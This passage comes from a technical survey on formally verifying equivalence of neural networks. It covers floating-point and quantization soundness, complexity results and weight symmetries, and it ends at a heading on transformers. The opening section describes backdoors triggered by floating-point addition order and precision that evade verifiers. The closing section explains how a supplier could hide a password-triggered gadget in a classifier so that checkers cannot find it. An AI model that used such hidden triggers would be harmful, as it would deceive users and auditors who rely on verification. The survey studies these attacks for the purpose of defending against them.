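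Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built backdoors triggered by how the machine does arithmetic. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the real-number output, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce. Their simplest trigger is a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Other triggers depend on the order of addition. One neuron sums 512 ones, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³. Adding them in that order gives 512, the correct answer, but if 2⁵³ is added first and subtracted last, every 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0.

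The researchers added these triggers to a digit classifier that was 98.11 percent accurate. When a trigger fired, the network changed its answers and its accuracy fell to 0.11 percent. They ran the networks with order triggers in eight environments, one for every combination of two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. They also tested ten setups of eight verifiers. The numbers in the table are for 64-bit arithmetic.

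| What the neuron adds | Left to right | Other orders can give | Environments where the backdoor fired | Verifier setups that caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁵³ in four parts, then 1, then −2⁵³ in four parts, all repeated 15 times | 0 | up to 15 | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| 1/256, repeated 512 times, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³ | 2 | 0 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| 1, repeated 512 times, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³ | 512 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

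No setup caught the precision trigger either. Szász and colleagues say the four successes in the second row were luck, because those verifiers happened to use wider intervals or a different order. With the first trigger, the network had 0.11 percent accuracy when PyTorch ran it on a graphics processor one image at a time, and 98.11 percent in batches of ten.

The same trick can produce two networks that are provably equivalent in real arithmetic but give different outputs when they run. Let s be the output of the neuron in the last row, and let g(x) = f(x) + 512 − s. In real arithmetic s is always 512, so f and g are equivalent and a verifier can correctly prove it. On a machine where s is 0, their outputs differ by 512 for every input.

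An ordinary trained network is much less vulnerable, because its sums do not combine numbers as far apart in size as 2⁵³ and 1. By a textbook estimate, the rounding error from adding n products in any order is at most about n·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the relative error of one rounding. For 784 products whose absolute values total 100, this bound is about 0.005 in 32-bit arithmetic. For the 512-ones neuron in 64-bit arithmetic, the bound is about 1,000, which exceeds the drop from 512 to 0. The attacks therefore matter most when the user does not trust the network's supplier.

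### What a verifier can still guarantee

A careful verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues prove that intervals computed this way contain the real-number output. The intervals also contain the deployed output if the machine always adds in the same order and the verifier copies its order, precision and rounding rules. If the order is unknown or varies, the guarantee for the deployed output fails. In the example with 2⁵³, a verifier that adds the ones first gets 2⁵³ + 2 for both bounds, so its interval excludes the 2⁵³ that another machine returns. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not reliably find the lowest possible result, and the researchers suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

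Many tools do not achieve even the first guarantee. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, July 2026) reports that several leading verifiers gave unsound results because they neglected rounding. PyRAT rounds in the safe direction on an ordinary processor, but its graphics-processor version relies on PyTorch, which does not let a program choose the rounding direction. Tsao and Talbot's solver, JET, rounds in the safe direction on graphics processors and combines this with a systematic search. Its intervals enclose the real-valued network, which protects against errors in the verifier's arithmetic but does not by itself cover every order in which a deployed network may perform its additions.

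In February 2026, Szász announced two verifiers for that harder problem, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic. They use an algorithm that accounts for different orders of addition, and according to Szász, they are the only verifiers that can bound the outputs of the backdoored networks. The work was still being prepared for publication at the time.

### Quantization step by step

Quantized networks avoid the ordering problem because they use integers, and integer addition is exact as long as the total fits in the register. Adding 784 products of 8-bit numbers takes at most 27 bits, and chips normally use 32. The usual way to quantize a number has three steps:

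1. Multiply the number by 2ᶠ, where F is the number of binary digits kept after the point.
2. Round to the nearest whole number.
3. If the result is outside the range that the available bits can represent, replace it with the nearest end of the range.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, give the example of 1.2345 with four bits, two of them after the point. Multiplying by 4 gives 4.938, which rounds to 5 and represents 1.25. In a small network from the same paper, a neuron has the weights 0.58 and −1.23 and receives the inputs 0.616 and 0.114. With four digits after the point, the calculation becomes:

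```
real:       0.58·0.616 − 1.23·0.114 = 0.217
quantized:  9·10 − 20·2 = 50
            50/16 = 3.125, rounded to 3
            3 represents 3/16 = 0.1875
```

Quantization introduces errors in a neuron's weights, its inputs and its computed value. Quantizing the value also caps it, so a quantized ReLU is a staircase function that is flat at both ends.

### Bounding the error of quantization

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) adapts differential verification to compare a network with its quantized version. It bounds the difference between the two networks layer by layer, widening the bounds by half a rounding step in each direction at every hidden neuron. Because neurons in the quantized network also have an upper limit, each can be in six states instead of three, so the ReLU rule has to cover 18 combinations of states instead of nine.

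In an example with two inputs, two hidden neurons and four-bit numbers, the extra rounding raises the largest output error on a small region from 0.044, when only the weights are quantized, to 0.067. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff can handle weight-only quantization but not the extra rounding.

If the bound is too loose, QEBVerif encodes both networks as a mixed-integer program, which makes the method complete in exact arithmetic. For classifiers, it checks only the score of the label that the original network predicts at the centre of the region. This is a weaker claim than epsilon-equivalence on all scores. The table shows how many of 150 claims the quick bounds proved for 8-bit digit classifiers when every pixel could change by up to 3 grey levels.

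| Hidden layers | Networks bounded separately | Difference tracked with ranges | Difference tracked with linear expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 neurons | 64 | 135 | 136 |
| 2 × 100 neurons | 0 | 66 | 108 |
| 3 × 100 neurons | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| 2 × 512 neurons | 1 | 50 | 128 |
| 4 × 1,024 neurons | 0 | 0 | 27 |

With coarser quantization, separate bounds can prove more than linear expressions. On the smallest test regions for one collision-avoidance network, linear expressions proved all 25 claims at 10 bits but none at 4 bits, where separate bounds proved 15. At 4 bits, the rounding terms added to the linear expressions are large and grow from layer to layer, while the upper limit on each neuron keeps the separate bounds tight.

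The researchers ran the complete method on the collision-avoidance network and on all of these digit networks except the largest. With an hour per task, the quick bounds alone proved 60 percent of the claims. Adding the mixed-integer program raised the share of settled tasks to 86 percent, and giving the solver the difference bounds for hidden neurons raised it to 89 percent.

### Encoding a quantized network exactly

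QVIP analyzes the quantized network itself and represents its rounding exactly. Let z be a neuron's weighted sum before rounding and y its output, a whole number from 0 to 63 in a 6-bit network. The encoding has one variable for each possible output and a very large constant M:

```
v₀ + v₁ + … + v₆₃ = 1          (each v is 0 or 1)
y = 0·v₀ + 1·v₁ + … + 63·v₆₃
z < 0.5·v₀ + 1.5·v₁ + … + 62.5·v₆₂ + M·v₆₃
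z ≥ −M·v₀ + 0.5·v₁ + … + 62.5·v₆₃
```

For example, if v₃ is 1, then y is 3 and z must be at least 2.5 and less than 3.5. A 10-bit neuron could need 1,024 variables, so QVIP first computes each neuron's range and drops the variables for outputs that cannot occur. In the small example network, this leaves 9 of the 64 variables for one neuron.

Zhang and colleagues tested QVIP on the robustness of single networks with 64 to 100 hidden neurons (858 to 894 neurons in total, including the 784 inputs). On a 6-bit digit classifier with 100 hidden neurons, where pixels could change by up to 2 grey levels, QVIP settled 97 of 100 tasks within two hours each, while an earlier SMT method settled 22. More bits did not necessarily make the problem harder. With two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and changes of up to 6 grey levels, QVIP settled 2 of 50 tasks at 6 bits and all 50 at 8 bits. The 8-bit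 network was more robust, and tasks tend to be hardest when the allowed change is near the size at which the network stops being robust.

The same constraints could express exact equivalence of two quantized networks by encoding both with shared inputs and checking whether any output can differ. But the solver would have to handle the rounding steps of both networks at once.

### Why whole numbers do not make the problem easy

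A quantized network has finitely many inputs, so we could in principle try them all, but a 784-pixel image with 8 bits per pixel has 2⁶²⁷² possible values. Because of rounding, we also can't use the shortcut of fixing which neurons are on or off and solving the rest with linear programming. A quantized neuron has a separate flat step for every value it can take, so there are many more cases to distinguish.

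Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that bit-exact verification of quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, with no limit on time. It contains both NP and coNP, and most theorists believe it is larger than either.

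The proof stores many cases in the bits of a single neuron. An example is the statement "for every x₁ there exists an x₂ such that exactly one of them is true". One neuron holds the bits 01, which list the possible values of x₁. Another holds the value of x₂ chosen for each case, say 10. Their bitwise XOR is 11, so the choice works in both cases and the statement is true. With k "for every" variables, each neuron needs 2ᵏ bits.

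The result therefore depends on how we write the problem down. Henzinger and colleagues specify a neuron's width as a binary number, so a width of 2⁵⁰ bits takes only 51 digits to write, although one such value would fill about 140 terabytes. They also let the output condition use logical operations on whole strings of bits, which is more than most practical claims need. Their best upper bound is NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check in exponential time, so the exact difficulty remains open.

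Real chips use perhaps 4 to 32 bits. If the width is fixed, counterexamples are short, so verification is in coNP, as it is for real-valued ReLU networks. The PSPACE result therefore does not show that 8-bit networks are harder to verify than real-valued ones. Integer arithmetic does not make the worst case easy, though, because the usual reduction from SAT also works for quantized networks, so verification is still coNP-hard.

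### What a claim about deployed networks has to specify

Exact equivalence is usually the wrong goal when two networks use different arithmetic. An 8-bit network can return only finitely many values, while a non-constant continuous function takes infinitely many on a box of inputs, so the two cannot match everywhere. Even an identical copy of a network may give different outputs on another chip. Exact equivalence still makes sense for two integer networks with the same number format, or for floating-point programs whose order of operations is fixed.

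Epsilon-equivalence can still hold after rounding if epsilon is increased to cover the rounding errors, because the errors add up as they do when engineers compress a network in stages. If f and g differ by less than 0.05 as real functions and each program stays within 0.005 of its own function, the programs differ by less than 0.06. Without a limit on the rounding errors, a proof about the real functions does not guarantee that the programs are close.

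An equivalence claim should name the arithmetic each network uses, such as "for every 8-bit image in this box, the output of f in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, with any order of addition, is within 0.1 of the output of g in 8-bit integers". QEBVerif models the integer network's rounding but not the original network's, which it treats as exact real arithmetic. It also does its own calculations in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

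Claims about labels need a margin of more than twice the largest change that rounding can make to a score. If rounding can change each score of g by up to 0.005, the program is certain to choose the proved label only where g's top score leads by more than 0.01. A counterexample found in real arithmetic may not make the programs' outputs differ, but engineers can check this by running both programs on the machines that will use them.

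## Why equivalence is hard to decide for ReLU networks

Even in exact arithmetic, every known method for proving equivalence takes too long on some pairs of networks. Deciding equivalence is coNP-complete, so if P differs from NP, no future method can be fast on every pair either. These results apply to networks treated as functions on the real numbers, with rational weights that can each be written exactly in finite length. Quantized networks can be harder, since verifying them is PSPACE-hard when the number of bits is not fixed.

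### From one network to two

The first results were about whether a single network has an input that satisfies one set of linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies another. An example is whether a collision-avoidance network can ever advise a turn towards the other aircraft. Guy Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found gaps in both halves of the proof and closed them.

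One half of the NP-completeness proof must show that every "yes" answer has a short certificate. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate, but they did not limit how many digits its real numbers might need. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of neurons that are on, which takes one bit per neuron and can be checked by solving a linear program.

The other half has to show that the problem is at least as hard as SAT. The proof turns each true-or-false variable into an input between 0 and 1, so it needs a small group of neurons that detects any value not close to 0 or 1. The group that Katz and colleagues used let every value between 0 and 1 through. They later repaired it in their own way, while Sälzer and Lange replaced it with this function, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1:

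```
max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2
```

They also proved that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

In 2021, Teuber and colleagues extended the result to two networks. They started with a single network N and a set of output constraints, then built a second network by adding neurons to N that encode the constraints. The two networks differ by at least ε somewhere exactly when some input satisfies the constraints, so a fast test for epsilon-equivalence would also solve the single-network problem. For top-1 equivalence, they first had to prove that the single-network problem is still NP-complete when all its constraints are strict inequalities, because the top label changes only if another score is strictly higher.

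In 2025, Stargalla and colleagues proved that deciding exact equivalence is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers that is at least two. Their proof reduces directly from SAT and takes only a few paragraphs.

### Turning a formula into a network

We start with a formula in n variables that joins m clauses with "and". Each clause joins some of the variables or their negations with "or". We write true as 1 and false as 0, so an assignment is a corner of the n-dimensional unit cube. We want a network F that returns a positive number near every corner that satisfies the formula and 0 everywhere else.

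F subtracts two kinds of penalty from a small positive number. The first kind applies to false clauses. It is max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of x for every plain variable in the clause and 1 − x for every negated one. At a corner, s is the number of parts of the clause that are true, so the penalty is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.

The second kind punishes inputs that are not corners. For each variable, it is the distance to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and four ReLU neurons can compute it:

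```
dist(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1/2) + 2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, −x)
```

With r = 1/(n + 1), the network is:

```
F(x) = max(0, r − (sum of all distances) − (sum of all clause penalties))
```

The first hidden layer has 4n + m neurons, and the second has a single neuron, which computes the outer maximum. A computer can construct this network in polynomial time.

If the formula is satisfiable, F is nonzero somewhere. At a satisfying corner, all distances and clause penalties are 0, so F returns r.

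If the formula is unsatisfiable, F is zero everywhere. For any input x, let z be the nearest corner, found by rounding each coordinate to 0 or 1, and let s be the total distance between x and z. Some clause is false at z, so its sum is 0 there. Moving from z to x changes that sum by at most s, so the clause's penalty at x is at least 1 − s. The distances add s to this, so the total penalty is at least 1, which is more than r, and F(x) is 0.

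So F is equivalent to the constant-zero network if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable. Recognising unsatisfiable formulas is coNP-complete, because SAT is NP-complete, so exact equivalence is coNP-hard. It is also in coNP, because an on/off pattern on which the two networks differ is a short certificate that they are not equivalent. (A transformer that accepts inputs of any length has no finite list of such patterns.) The hardness proof extends to deeper networks, because F's output is never negative and added hidden layers can pass it through unchanged. The proof also works if equivalence is required only on the unit cube, because the cube contains all the corners.

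For example, the formula (not x₁) and (x₁ or x₂) has two variables, so r is 1/3, and the network is:

```
F(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 1/3 − dist(x₁) − dist(x₂) − max(0, x₁) − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂))
```

| Input | Distances | Penalty for "not x₁" | Penalty for "x₁ or x₂" | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
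| (0, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.133 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The only satisfying assignment makes x₁ false and x₂ true, and F is positive only near that corner.

The formula x₁ and (not x₁) is unsatisfiable. It has one variable, so r is 1/2:

```
F(x₁) = max(0, 1/2 − dist(x₁) − max(0, 1 − x₁) − max(0, x₁))
```

The two clause penalties add up to 1 when x₁ is between 0 and 1, and to more than 1 outside that range. F is therefore zero everywhere, even though it has seven neurons and all their weights are nonzero.

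The clause penalties would be enough without the distances in this example, but some formulas need both. One such formula has the four clauses (x₁ or x₂), (x₁ or not x₂), (not x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂). Every assignment makes one of them false, so the formula is unsatisfiable. But at (0.5, 0.5), each clause has a sum of 1 and a penalty of 0. Without the distances, F would be positive there and the reduction would give the wrong answer.

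### Why random tests miss the difference

Suppose a formula has 20 variables and one satisfying assignment. Then r is 1/21, and F can be positive only where every coordinate is within 1/21 of its value at the satisfying corner. These points form a cube with sides of 1/21 inside the unit cube, so a random point from the unit cube falls among them with probability 21⁻²⁰, about 4 in 10²⁷. The chance of finding a difference is even lower, because the 20 distances must also sum to less than 1/21. Even if the chance were 21⁻²⁰, a program that tried a billion random points per second would need about nine billion years on average to find a difference.

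The difference at the corner is only 1/21. Multiplying the network's last weight by 21 million raises the output there to a million, but a random test is no more likely to find the difference.

A tester who knows how F works would try the corners instead. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, which a computer can check in seconds. With 200 variables there are about 10⁶⁰ corners, too many to check. Modern SAT solvers can often solve much larger formulas by exploiting their structure, but no known algorithm is fast on every formula.

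### Proofs that are too long to write down

Because equivalence is coNP-complete, some pairs of equivalent networks probably have no short proof that they are equivalent. A satisfiable formula, by contrast, always has a short certificate, although finding it can take a very long time.

Unless NP = coNP, no proof format can give every true equivalence a proof of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time. Such proofs would be certificates for "yes" answers, so equivalence would be in NP. Every problem in coNP reduces to equivalence, so all of coNP would then be in NP, and the two classes would be equal. Most theorists believe that they differ. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because it implies P ≠ NP but nobody has proved the converse.

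So if NP and coNP differ, then for any proof format and any polynomial limit on proof length, some true equivalences have no proof within the limit. This result applies to infinite families of networks. It doesn't show that any particular pair's equivalence is unprovable, because we could design a format that includes that equivalence as an axiom.

The record of a branch-and-bound run is a proof in this sense. It lists the splits and a bound for every final branch, and a second program can check it. If NP and coNP differ, no rule for choosing splits can keep this record polynomial in the size of the networks for all equivalent pairs. A better search can find a short proof sooner only when one exists.

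The two possible answers can therefore need proofs of very different lengths. A satisfying assignment of 200 bits is enough to prove that a formula with 200 variables is satisfiable. To prove that it is unsatisfiable, we could list all of the about 10⁶⁰ assignments and show that each one fails, and nobody knows a proof format that is always much shorter. Many equivalences still have short proofs. If an engineer makes a copy of a network by reordering the neurons in a layer, the new order proves that the copy is equivalent. Long proofs become a problem when the reason for the equivalence is unknown or differs across many separate cases.

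### One hidden layer

With one hidden layer, exact equivalence is in P. Stargalla and colleagues prove this by checking whether the bends in the two functions cancel. The joined network, which outputs the difference of f and g, also has one hidden layer:

```
D(x) = B + a₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₛ·max(0, wₛ·x + bₛ)
```

Each neuron bends D along the set of points where its input is 0, which is a line if there are two inputs and a hyperplane if there are more. The test first groups the neurons that bend along the same hyperplane. Let u be the input of one neuron in a group. The input of every other neuron in the group is then a multiple of u, say cᵢ·u, where cᵢ can be negative. Since max(0, −u) equals max(0, u) − u, the whole group simplifies to:

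```
(something affine) + (sum of aᵢ·|cᵢ|) · max(0, u)
```

The bend disappears exactly when the sum of aᵢ·|cᵢ| is 0. Bends along different hyperplanes cannot cancel each other, because most points on one hyperplane lie on none of the others. So D is affine if the sum is 0 for every group, and otherwise the networks differ. An affine function of n inputs is zero everywhere if it is zero at the origin and at the n points where one coordinate is 1 and the rest are 0. The test therefore ends by evaluating D at these n + 1 points.

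For example, we can write the larger of two numbers in two ways:

```
f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂)
g(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₂ − x₁) + max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₁)
```

The difference f − g has six neurons in three groups:

| Line | Neurons in f − g | Sum of aᵢ·\|cᵢ\| |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = x₂ | max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₂ − x₁) | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| x₂ = 0 | max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂) | 1 − 1 = 0 |
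| x₁ = 0 | −max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁) | −1 + 1 = 0 |

All the bends cancel, so f − g is affine. It is 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so f and g are equivalent. This proof doesn't require searching the six neurons' on/off patterns, of which there can be up to 64.

The same test works on a box. A hyperplane that does not pass through the interior of the box has no effect, because its neurons are always on or always off there. The final evaluations can use points inside the box.

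This method fails when there is a second hidden layer, because where a second-layer neuron bends depends on which first-layer neurons are on, and the neuron may never switch on at all. In F, the single second-layer neuron switches on for some input if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

### Closeness is harder than equality

With one hidden layer, we can check quickly whether two networks compute the same function, but it is still hard to check whether their outputs are within ε of each other. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) implies this hardness by proving that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with one hidden layer and no biases ever returns a positive number.

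Their proof uses a graph in which each edge has a whole number as its weight, possibly a negative one. A cut divides the nodes into two groups, and its weight is the total weight of the edges between the groups. It is NP-complete to decide whether some cut has positive weight. The network has one input per node and adds up this term over all edges:

```
weight of edge (i, j) · [max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ)]
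```

The expression in square brackets is |xᵢ − xⱼ|. If we set the inputs to 1 for one group of nodes and 0 for the other, the network returns the weight of the cut.

Other inputs can produce a positive output only if some cut does. For example, a graph might have nodes 1, 2 and 3, with weight 2 on edge (1, 2), −1 on edge (2, 3) and −3 on edge (1, 3). For the input (3, 1, 0), the network returns 2·2 − 1·1 − 3·3 = −6. A threshold between 0 and 1 separates nodes 1 and 2 from node 3, which is a cut of weight −4. A threshold between 1 and 3 separates node 1 from the other two, which is a cut of weight −1. Multiplying each cut weight by the length of its interval and adding the results gives 1·(−4) + 2·(−1) = −6, the same as the network's output. This calculation works for every graph and every input, so if no cut has positive weight, the output is never positive.

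To turn this into a question about closeness, we restrict the inputs to the unit cube and let W be the sum of the absolute values of the edge weights. The network's output is then never below −W. Its maximum is 0 if no cut is positive and at least 1 otherwise, because the weights are integers. Let f be this network, g the network that always returns −W, and ε = W + 1. The difference f − g is never negative, and it stays below ε exactly when no cut is positive. A fast test for epsilon-equivalence would therefore solve the cut problem. In the example, W is 6 and ε is 7. Separating node 2 from the others gives a cut of weight 2 − 1 = 1, so the difference at (0, 1, 0) is 1 + 6 = 7, and f and g are not ε-equivalent. To use a different ε, we can multiply both outputs by a constant.

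Approximate equality is therefore harder to decide than exact equality, even though it is the weaker claim. Two networks are exactly equal only if every bend cancels in their difference, which we can check one hyperplane at a time. If the networks only need to be close, many small bends can remain, and we have to find how large a difference those bends can add up to.

The problem remains hard on small regions. If a ReLU network f has no biases, then f(s·x) = s·f(x) for every positive s, so if its output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Froese and colleagues use this to prove that checking an upper limit on the output is coNP-hard on any region with an interior, however small. The worst-case hardness therefore also applies to boxes around a chosen image.

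### Few neurons or few inputs

The problem becomes feasible when only a few neurons can switch between on and off. Sälzer and Lange note that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, by solving one linear program for each on/off pattern. Within a given region, only the unstable neurons count toward this bound, meaning those that are on for some inputs and off for others. If two large networks have ten unstable neurons between them on a small box, 1,024 patterns cover every case.

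Equivalence is also easier to decide when the networks have few inputs. With two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a line in the plane. If the layer has 100 neurons, their lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 pieces, so at most 5,051 of the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable on/off patterns can occur. Within each piece, the second-layer neurons receive affine functions of the two network inputs, so a second layer of 100 neurons divides each piece into at most 5,051 smaller ones. The total is at most about 25.5 million.

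In general, a layer of n neurons divides a d-dimensional input space into about nᵈ pieces, and each further layer multiplies the number by up to nᵈ again. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that lists all the pieces in about n^(L·d) steps, where L is the number of hidden layers, with a polynomial amount of work at each step. The algorithm can decide whether a network is zero everywhere, and therefore whether two networks are equivalent. Its running time is polynomial for fixed L and d, but the exponent grows quickly. With five inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, n^(L·d) is 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. With 784 inputs, it is far larger than 2²⁰⁰, the number of on/off patterns of the 200 neurons if we ignore the inputs.

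Froese and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) stands for any function that grows more slowly than n, such as √n. 3-SAT is the version of SAT in which each clause has at most three parts. The hypothesis allows improvements from 2ⁿ to, say, 1.3ⁿ, but the time must still grow exponentially. It is unproved, and it is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would allow a running time like 2^√n.

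The network F has as many inputs as the formula has variables. So if the hypothesis holds, no algorithm can decide exact equivalence for networks with two hidden layers and n inputs in 2^o(n) steps, even when the networks' size is only polynomial in n.

The stronger result needs a reduction with very few inputs, so each input has to carry more information than a true-or-false value. The 2026 paper starts from the problem of finding a clique, a set of nodes that are all joined to each other, in a graph whose nodes have k colours. The clique must contain one node of each colour. The network has one input per colour, and each node has its own whole number. Setting an input to a node's number selects that node. The numbers come from a list such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which no two pairs have the same sum.

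The hidden neurons form narrow spikes of height 1. For each colour, there is a spike at the number of every node with that colour. For each pair of colours, there is a spike wherever the two inputs add up to the sum of the numbers of two nodes joined by an edge. Suppose the red nodes are numbered 1 and 2, the blue nodes are numbered 4 and 8, and an edge joins 2 to 4. The network then has a spike where the red and blue inputs add up to 6. The other red and blue pairs add up to 5, 9 and 10, so none of them triggers this spike.

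With k colours, there are k node spikes and k(k − 1)/2 edge spikes to reach at once. The total output reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 if the clique exists, and otherwise it is lower by at least 1. A single neuron in a second hidden layer can subtract 1 less than this total, so the network outputs zero everywhere exactly when there is no clique. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that any algorithm for finding such cliques needs an exponent that grows in proportion to k, which is also the number of inputs d, so the exponent of n in any algorithm for equivalence must grow in proportion to d. This rules out running times like 2ᵈ·n³, which would have made equivalence easy to decide for networks with 20 inputs.

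Depth also makes equivalence hard to decide. Froese and colleagues show that even with one input, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network ever returns a positive number if the number of layers can grow. Each layer of a deep network can fold the number line again, so the number of linear pieces can double with each layer, even with only a few neurons per layer. Adding a final ReLU neuron makes the output zero everywhere exactly when the original network's output is never positive, so it is also hard to decide whether such a network is exactly equivalent to one that always returns zero.

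### Different weights for the same function

We can't decide equivalence just by comparing weights, because different weights can compute the same function. As in the maximum network, we can permute the neurons in a hidden layer, or multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number λ and divide its outgoing weights by λ, without changing the function. The number must be positive because max(0, λz) equals λ·max(0, z) for every z only if λ is not negative, and we can't divide by zero.

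If these were the only symmetries, we could scale every neuron so that its incoming weights had length 1 and then look for matching neurons in the two networks. The hard cases arise because other changes can also leave the function intact. For example, suppose a network has the first-layer neurons h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), followed by one neuron in the second layer:

```
max(0, h₁ − h₂ − 1)
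```

The second-layer neuron is on only when h₁ is greater than 1, so the values of h₁ near 0 do not matter. We can replace h₁ with max(0, x₁ − 0.5) and change the last term from −1 to −0.5. If x₁ is at least 0.5, the two changes cancel. If x₁ is less than 0.5, the second-layer neuron is off in both versions. The function is the same, but no permutation or scaling turns one set of weights into the other.

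In May 2026, Gegenfurtner and colleagues classified all such symmetries for one family of networks and used them to derive a polynomial-time test for exact equivalence. The networks have two hidden layers, and the first is a bottleneck with no more neurons than there are inputs. The weights must also be generic, meaning free of special coincidences such as one neuron's weights being a combination of the others'. Random weights are generic with probability 1.

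Because of the bottleneck, the first layer can produce every vector of non-negative numbers, so the signs of a second-layer neuron's weights and bias determine what the neuron can do. If they are all negative, it never switches on, and if they are all positive, it never switches off and is therefore affine. In the third special case, shown in the example, every second-layer neuron has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, while its other weights and its bias are negative. This hides the first-layer neuron's bend. In all other cases, the function determines the weights up to permutation and scaling.

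The test works as follows:

1. Remove the second-layer neurons that never switch on, and use the signs to check whether either network hides a first-layer neuron.
2. Match the first-layer neurons of the two networks up to order and scale, leaving out a hidden one. If they do not match, the functions differ.
3. If no neuron is hidden, treat the remaining layers as networks with one hidden layer whose inputs are non-negative, and compare their bends.
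4. If a neuron is hidden, check whether a shift like the one in the example turns one network into the other. This comes down to linear conditions on a single unknown number. If the second layer has only one neuron, some first-layer neurons may also have reversed signs, but the matching in step 2 reveals which ones.

The special cases are rare among random weights. For networks with ten neurons in each hidden layer, bounds from the same paper imply that between 99.0 and 99.5 percent of possible weights, by volume, are unique up to permutation and scaling.

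This does not contradict the hardness proof. The network F has at least four first-layer neurons for each input variable, so it has no bottleneck. Its weights are also far from generic, since several neurons for the same variable bend along parallel hyperplanes.

Some practical networks have the right shape. A digit classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons has a bottleneck, while the particle-jet classifiers, with 16 inputs and at least 20 neurons in the first layer, have none. But the test decides only exact equality on the whole input space. After pruning or retraining, the answer will almost always be "no", which does not show how close the copy is to the original. Pruning and rounding can also create the coincidences that the test excludes, such as many weights that are exactly zero.

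Gegenfurtner and colleagues explain why the method is difficult to extend. If the first layer is wider than the input, its possible outputs form a union of many separate pieces, whose number may grow exponentially. In deeper networks, examining pairs of neighbouring layers is not enough. They construct a network with three hidden layers in which the weights of the first and second layers are unique when considered alone, as are the weights of the second and third, but the weights of the whole network are not unique. The first two layers produce only a limited range of values, for which every neuron in the third layer is active. The third layer is therefore affine on that range, so its weights can vary as long as the output weights compensate.

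### Are trained networks hard cases?

The usual objection to these results is that they describe the worst case. SAT solvers are useful in industry even though SAT is NP-complete, and nobody trains a network to represent an adversarially chosen formula. Some evidence supports this view. Teuber and colleagues agree with earlier researchers that the number of pieces an exact verifier must visit usually stays far below the worst case. Stargalla and colleagues point to evidence that networks trained by gradient descent have fewer linear regions than they could have, and suggest that this might allow faster algorithms.

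However, a network with few linear regions is not necessarily easy to verify. If a formula is unsatisfiable, F is zero everywhere and has just one linear region, but recognising this is as hard as proving the formula unsatisfiable. An exact verifier has to work through the on/off patterns that can occur, and there may be many of them even if the function is the same on all of them. When comparing two networks, it has to consider the patterns of both, and small differences between a network and its copy add more.

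No one has proved that equivalence is easy to decide for trained networks, either. Such a theorem would need a property that training reliably produces, that a computer can check, and that guarantees a fast proof. The known tractable families are restricted in other ways, such as having one hidden layer, few inputs or a bottleneck. Experiments cannot settle the question. VeryDiff left many queries about pruned digit classifiers unresolved, but the cause may be loose bounds rather than hard queries. Hardness results describe how running time grows over an infinite family of networks, so they do not predict how long any one pair will take.

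The worst case matters more if the user does not trust the network's supplier. A supplier can choose a formula, build F from it, and add a large multiple of F to one of the scores of an honest classifier f. The result is equivalent to f exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The supplier could pick a secret assignment and then write a formula that the assignment satisfies, for example one stating that the input encodes a password with a particular cryptographic hash. Anyone who knows the password can then change the classifier's answer, while a verifier has to break the hash to find the difference. In this simple form, the extra neurons are easy to notice, and a cautious user could reject any network that contains them. But noticing them does not prove that they ever activate, and a supplier could try to hide them among the other weights.

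## Equivalence of transformers on inputs of any length

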